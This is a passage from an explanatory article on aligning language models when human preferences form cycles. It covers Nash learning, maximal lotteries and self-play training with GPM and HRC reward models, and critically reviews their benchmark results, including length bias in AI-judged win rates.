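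In an uneven cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A to B, 60% preferred B to C and 80% preferred C to A. The margins are 20, 20 and 60 points, so the solution gives A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. Bradley-Terry ranks C first, but the solution gives B most often because only B beats C. If B were less common, always answering C would win more than half the time.

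The opponent has to be able to adapt, because against a fixed opponent each response has one average win rate, which works like an ordinary score. Always giving the response with the highest win rate is then a best strategy.

In practice, both players also pay a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in RLHF. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty gives the game exactly one equilibrium, which the practical algorithms aim for. The strength of the penalty, β, matters a lot. Suppose the starting model answers A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. In the two-thirds cycle, the equilibrium is:

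| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| β = 0.01 | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| Approaching 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Bradley-Terry's equal scores would leave the model at 80%, 10% and 10% for any β above zero.

### When the solution is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties and as the penalty approaches zero, the solution is to always give one response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. An opponent that gives any other response against it wins less than half the time. If no response beats all the others, a model that always gives the same response can be beaten by an opponent that gives a different one.

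A cycle is therefore not enough to produce a mixture. In one of their examples, A, B and C form a cycle, but 53% of raters prefer D to A, 52% prefer D to B, and 51% prefer D to C. The solution is to answer D every time, although nearly half of the raters prefer the alternative in each comparison.

If there is no overall winner, the solution uses only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, though it may leave out some members of that group. In an example from Liu and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A, each with a two-thirds majority. The solution gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and never gives D, because that mixture beats D 56% of the time.

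They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, and prove that an overall winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, the chance of one falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But this result, like their theorem on cycles, assumes a panel of fixed size. In the population they draw the panel from, the response with the largest weight beats all the others, so Nash learning with enough raters would settle on that response alone.

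### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists already knew this solution as a "maximal lottery", which Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn developed in 1984. It gives each option a probability of being picked. When it is compared with any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer its pick as prefer the other lottery's pick. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning without a penalty produces a maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random.

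The researchers tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and a prompt asking for a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons for each simulated population. They trained one copy of the model with a scalar reward model and PPO, and another by self-play, in which the model's answers compete with one another.

| Simulated raters | Scalar reward and PPO | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
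| Two rank the colours red, green, blue; three rank them blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same five raters, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three raters whose rankings form a cycle | Always green | Each colour about 33% |

The first two rows reproduce the earlier five-rater example, in which adding an option changes the Bradley-Terry winner. Self-play produced the majority winner, blue, in both rows.

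The scores in the last row should be equal, but sampling error gives one colour a slightly higher score, and PPO with a weak penalty then trains the model to always choose that colour. The same amount of error would typically change each colour's share in the maximal lottery by only about three percentage points.

These experiments confirm that the algorithms can reach the solutions theory predicts when the model chooses among three one-word answers. The preferences were simulated, so the experiments did not test whether people would be happier with the trained models.

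Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical guarantee about how well the maximal lottery satisfies raters. Suppose raters value each response between 0 and 1 and choose by the logistic formula, with odds of e^η in favour of a response worth 1 over one worth 0. Comparisons do not fully reveal how strongly people feel, so any method may miss the response with the highest average value. For large η, that response's average value is at most about η/2 times that of the maximal lottery, and no method that sees one comparison per rater has a better worst-case ratio. For Bradley-Terry training without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. These results do not establish which method does better in typical cases.

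Exact duplicates also leave the other responses' probabilities unchanged. If a developer adds a copy of A to the two-thirds cycle, A and its copy share A's one-third probability. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

### Whose ideal point to train towards

An ideal-point model predicts what each rater wants, so a developer has to decide how to train the language model when raters want different things. The developer can train it to serve each person according to their own ideal point, train it towards the average point, or let the raters vote.

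The three raters on the circle show how much this choice matters. The average of their ideal points is the centre, which is equally far from A, B and C, so averaging doesn't favour any of these responses. But a language model can write a new response, such as D, which is at the centre, with medium length and average formality, and is every rater's second choice.

| Target | What the model writes | Average squared distance from a rater's ideal |
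|---|---|---|
| Each rater's own point, using A, B and C | A, B or C, depending on the rater | 0.27 |
| The average point | D for everyone | 1.00 |
| A maximal lottery over A, B and C | Each response one third of the time | 2.00 |

The compromise, D, is better than the lottery for every rater if dissatisfaction grows with squared distance, but worse if people need a close match. Suppose a response is useful only when its squared distance is below 0.5. Then D is useful to nobody, the lottery is useful to each rater a third of the time, and personal responses are useful to everyone.

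D would also win a vote against each of A, B and C, since two of the three raters prefer it in each case. Nash learning with all four responses would therefore train the model to always answer D. But adding a fifth response, E, can bring the cycle back. If E is halfway between the ideal points at 30 and 150 degrees, those two raters prefer it to D. Then E beats D, D beats A, and A beats E. Whether there is an overall winner can therefore depend on which responses the language model produces during training.

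When people's ideal responses lie along a line, majority voting favours the median ideal and averaging favours the mean, so the two methods can give different answers even when majority preferences contain no cycle.

Serving each rater's own point gives the best match, but the developer must know who is asking and have enough of that person's comparisons. Halpern and colleagues also warn that this approach could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

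### Self-play training with GPM and HRC

Two studies have trained language models with reward models that permit cycles. In each round of training, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model compares them with one another, and training makes the more successful responses more likely. A method called SPPO measures a response's success by its average win rate. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also introduces GPO, which uses the average preference score instead.

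Average win rate and average preference score can rank responses differently. A response that wins 90% of the time against one rival and 40% against another has an average win rate of 65% and an average preference score of 0.90. A response that wins 70% of the time against both has a higher average win rate but a lower average score, 0.85. GPO therefore gives more weight to one-sided victories than a method based on win rate would.

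The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-turbo. The judge tends to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length. The results after the third round were:

| Reward model size and method | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
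|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

In all 12 such comparisons across the three rounds, GPM had the higher raw win rate but also gave longer answers. Its length-controlled win rate was lower in 10 of them. The paper emphasizes the raw win rates. Longer answers can be better, but these results give little reason to think that GPM improved anything besides length.

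*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison with newly trained reward models and another AI judge, and added HRC. It also tested Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The table again shows the third round:

| Reward model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (2 billion) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (8 billion) | Arena-Hard (2 billion) | Arena-Hard (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
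| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

Here GPM's answers were only slightly longer than Bradley-Terry's, and its length-controlled win rate was higher in five of six comparisons over the three rounds. The leads in the final round were under one point and could easily be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, GPM did better than Bradley-Terry with the smaller reward model and worse with the larger one.

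HRC has a clearer lead with the smaller reward model, especially with DSPPO, a version of SPPO that changes the balance between HRC's two parts. In round t, DSPPO multiplies the ranking part of the preference score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t:

| Round | Weight of the ranking part | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

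In the first round, the cyclic part has no weight, so every response has a single score. After that round, HRC with the smaller reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 40.3%, compared with 37.4% for Bradley-Terry. The ability to represent cycles cannot explain that lead. Reversing the schedule, so that training starts with the cyclic part alone, lowered the final result with the larger reward model from 41.9% to 38.7%. The study did not include a run that used the ranking part alone for all three rounds, which would show whether the cyclic part adds anything.

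The theory behind these methods also guarantees little after only three rounds of training. Both papers prove that the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. The benchmarks test the model from the last round, which may be further from the equilibrium. In a cycle, if A becomes too common, C wins more often and its probability rises. B's probability then rises because B beats C, and the probabilities keep circling.

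Neither benchmark can show whether a language model serves people who disagree, because AI judges make the comparisons. In the second study, a person agreed with one judge on 442 of 500 pairs, but one person cannot represent several groups with different tastes. Both benchmarks also compare the model with a fixed opponent, so a mixture of responses can never score higher than the best single response.

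### For and against random choice

The case for a random choice is strongest when the cycle is real and the developer knows nothing about the user. Whichever single answer the model gives, a majority would then prefer some particular alternative. No alternative beats the maximal lottery more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues add that drawing from a mixture of models preserves variety over repeated use, when models would otherwise recycle a few high-scoring answers. They say this can be especially useful in creative work.

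But each user sees only one answer at a time. In the two-thirds cycle, every rater gets their favourite response a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. Someone who asks the same question twice may get conflicting advice. If the cycle is only sampling noise from a small panel, randomizing adds inconsistency without representing anyone's views.

A maximal lottery also does not give groups a share in proportion to their size. In the colour experiment with five raters, 40% ranked red first, but the lottery never chooses red. A developer who wants proportional shares could pick a rater at random and give that person's favourite, which would produce red 40% of the time and blue 60%. In the two-thirds cycle, both methods choose each response a third of the time.

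A model correctly trained to give a mixture of responses will still give the same answer to a prompt every time if the developer sets it to always choose the most likely next word.

Showing several answers avoids much of this problem. If the model displays A, B and C together, every rater on the circle can pick their favourite. The user has more to read, but the developer also learns something about that user's ideal point from each choice.
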